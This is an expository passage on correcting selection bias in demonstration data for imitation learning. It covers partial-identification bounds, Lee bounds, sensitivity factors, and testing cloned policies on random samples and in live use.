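Some people will refuse again. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, handle this by considering every answer those people could have given. In their experiment on news articles about political division, 536 of 1,980 participants did not complete a later survey, so the effect of the article could have been anywhere from −1.54 to 1.71 on a scale of 0 to 6. The researchers then offered a random 100 of the missing participants $4 instead of the original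 $1, and 72 answered. This narrowed the possible range to between −0.34 and 0.57.

This method assumes that people behave the same way in the follow-up as they would have in the original round, an assumption Coppock and colleagues call outcome stability. A larger payment or a different way of collecting the data can violate it. Using random invitations as an instrument for Heckman's correction carries the same risk.

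The need for consent limits how far a company can press people who decline to be recorded. A second request from an employer can feel like an order, and someone who refused because of a disability or an immigration case should not have to explain why. A company can make only one further request, sent by someone outside the person's management, and accept that some of the population will stay unrecorded.

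### Bounds when selection remains unknown

Suppose that a company records a share r of all visits to a state, and that a share p of the recorded visits show a certain action. Let u be the unknown share among the unrecorded visits. The true share is then

q = rp + (1 − r)u

Since u is between 0 and 1, q is between rp and rp + 1 − r. If the company records 30% of visits and 90% of those show the action, the true share is between 27% and 97%. The width of this range equals the share of visits that went unrecorded, which is 70 percentage points here. Recording more people at the same rate would not narrow it.

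*Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) gives this bound in a general form. The bound requires no assumption about why data are missing, but the analyst must know r. To bound an average, such as mean speed, the analyst also needs the lowest and highest possible values. Stronger assumptions give narrower conclusions that are harder to believe, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

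In imitation learning, r is often unknown because the states in unrecorded episodes are missing too. In the narrow aisle, the data included 190 of the 300 drivers who entered, and 100 of those 190 were speeding. With a door counter, the bounds on the share of drivers speeding there are 33% and 70%, a range that includes the true 67%. Without one, the analyst has to allow for the possibility that all 200 unrecorded drivers entered the aisle. Manski's formula for this case widens the range to 26–77%.

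The analyst can narrow the bound by assuming a limit on how strong the selection is. Suppose the recording probabilities for the action and its alternatives differ by at most a factor of 2. The recorded odds are 9 to 1, so by Bayes' rule the true odds are between 4.5 and 18 to 1, or 82% to 95%. The analyst could instead assume that the recorded and unrecorded shares differ by at most K, as in *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025). If the company records visits at random, the analyst can calculate how likely the difference is to exceed K, but with volunteers the analyst has to choose K by judgement.

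| Assumption about the unrecorded visits | Range for the true share |
|---|---|
| None | 27% to 97% |
| Their share differs from the recorded 90% by at most 20 points | 76% to 97% |
| Recording probabilities differ by at most a factor of 2 | 82% to 95% |
| Selection is ignorable given the state | 90% |

A narrow range can exclude the true rate. At the warehouse junction, the recorded odds for the shortcut are 8 to 3, and a factor of 2 gives a range of 57% to 84%. The true rate of 40% lies outside this range because the real factor was 4. As Wang, Xu and colleagues point out, the observed data cannot show whether selection is ignorable, or how large this factor is. A random share or a follow-up sample can show both.

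Without such a sample, the analyst can calculate how strong selection must be to change a decision. A policy that always takes the most common action would choose wrongly at the junction if shortcut-takers were more than 2.7 times as likely to be recorded. In the example with 90%, the factor would have to exceed 9. Judging whether a ninefold difference is plausible is often easier than estimating the true factor.

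Peter Aronow and Donald Lee published a version of this bound for numerical outcomes in 2013. Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2017) tightened it in *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* by making assumptions about the shape of the distribution. They estimated what Aymara students in Chile would have averaged on a university entrance test if all of them had taken it. The 847 who took it averaged 502. If some students were up to 9 times as likely to take the test as others, the average for all students would be between 410 and 591. Assuming a symmetric distribution narrowed this to between 426 and 578. They also tried assuming log-concavity, which rules out distributions with two peaks and so would be a bad assumption when some drivers pass a post on the left and others on the right.

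Bounds can become useless over many steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews a method for evaluating policies when a hidden variable may have changed the odds of the recorded actions by up to a factor of Γ. In medical examples, the bounds stayed informative at values of Γ above 5 if only one decision was affected, but stopped being informative at about 1.5 if every decision could be affected. Selection should behave similarly when people can stop recording at any step, since a factor of 2 at each of ten steps multiplies to 1,024. If people keep or drop whole episodes, though, the factor applies only once per episode.

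The economist David Lee developed a different kind of bound for comparing two groups. Suppose a company gives a new controller to ten randomly chosen operators and the old one to ten others, and wants to know how much time the new one saves. Five operators with the old controller upload recordings, which average 30 seconds. Six with the new controller upload recordings, which take 20, 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 seconds. If the new controller never makes anyone less willing to upload, one of those six would not have uploaded with the old controller. Removing the slowest recording gives an average of 24 seconds and removing the fastest gives 26, so the new controller saves between 4 and 6 seconds for people who would upload with either controller.

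Lee's bounds don't need an instrument, but they require random assignment and an effect on recording that goes in only one direction. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2008) applied them to a US job-training programme, where wages are known only for people with jobs. Four years after random assignment, the bounds on the wage effect were −3.7% to 11.2%, compared with worst-case bounds of −75% to 80%. Even a slight violation of the one-direction requirement can make the bounds exclude the true effect. In an example from *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023), they run from 0.02 to 1.46 when the true effect is zero. For demonstrations, the method can show whether equipment changes behaviour, but it does not recover the behaviour of people who never upload.

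### Testing a correction

Clones are usually tested on held-back episodes, which have the same selection bias as the training data. Wang, Xu and colleagues give the example of people who rate only the films they enjoy. Comedies and horror films may then both have only five-star ratings, including any ratings held back for testing. *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) makes the same point about recommendation systems, where test data drawn at random from recorded choices still favour popular items.

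Such a test can be a poor guide to how well a policy performs on a robot. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket, using 12 to 200 demonstrations, and compared their errors on 25 held-back demonstrations with their results in 930 runs on a real robot arm. Among policies trained on 200 demonstrations, those with lower errors tended to do worse on the robot. The type with the lowest error, a diffusion policy, succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs.

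The most common failure was an arm that never left its resting position. This happened in 96% of runs with that diffusion policy and 47% of runs with another type, SmolVLA. Every demonstrator had moved the arm, so the held-back demonstrations could not include this failure. They also contained idle moments before the demonstrator began, when staying still was correct, so a policy that never moved did well on them. After Cowling cut those moments from the training data, the diffusion policy's success rate rose from 5% to 49%, while its measured error rose slightly.

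Error on the held-back demonstrations was still informative about how a policy performed once the arm started moving. SmolVLA and a policy called π0.5 had almost the same error, and they succeeded in 71% and 73% of the runs in which the arm moved. Over all runs, SmolVLA succeeded in 38% and π0.5 in 73%. The study covers one task on one robot, and the room was darker than during the demonstrations, which caused some of the runs in which the arm didn't move. Who volunteered did not cause the problem in this study, but a test set of volunteers' recordings has the same kind of gap, since it lacks whatever the volunteers never did.

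Cowling proposes testing for this failure by showing the policy the opening images of each demonstration and checking whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. The equivalent for selection bias is to test the policy on a small random sample of the target population. At the warehouse junction, the uncorrected clone had a lower loss on the held-back recordings than a policy with the true shortcut rate, but on a random sample of drivers its loss would be higher, at 0.91 compared with 0.67.

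Such a sample can be much smaller than the training data. *Debiased Recommendation with Neural Stratification* (2022) uses a standard dataset of song ratings, with 311,704 training ratings of songs that users chose themselves and 54,000 test ratings from 5,400 users who each rated ten random songs. A sample of 100 random drivers would estimate the shortcut rate with a standard error of about 5 points. That is enough to detect a clone that takes the shortcut 66% of the time, as it did after the incomplete weighting by shift, but not to distinguish 40% from 45%. The sample would also include only about five people from a group that makes up 5% of the population, so the company should sample small groups at a higher rate and weight them back to their share of the population.

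The drivers used to test a correction should be different from those used to set its weights. *Bounding System-Induced Biases in Recommender Systems with A Randomized Dataset* (2023) uses 10% of its random data for training, 10% for tuning and 80% for the final test. The measure also has to suit the sample. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Debias Can Be Unreliable* that a common score for recommendations gives different results on randomly chosen items than on the complete set. Similarly, a random sample of single steps can be used to check a clone's action probabilities, but not whether the clone completes the task.

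Measuring task completion requires testing the policies in live use. The company can randomly assign the corrected and uncorrected policies to different sessions and compare their success rates within each user group. Suppose 90% of users work with a mouse and 10% with a screen reader. The correction raises the success rate for screen-reader users from 45% to 65% and lowers it for mouse users from 90% to 88%. Overall success rises only from 85.5% to 85.7%, so a company that looked only at the total would conclude the correction had done nothing. With 100 screen-reader sessions for each policy, the 20-point gain has a standard error of about 7 points.

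The comparison has to include every session that began, including those the user abandoned, because counting only completed sessions would select on the outcome again. It will still leave out people who have already stopped using the product. The company also needs to know which group each user belongs to, but recording screen-reader use can reveal a disability. It could ask users to volunteer that information, but the group results would then leave out anyone who declined.
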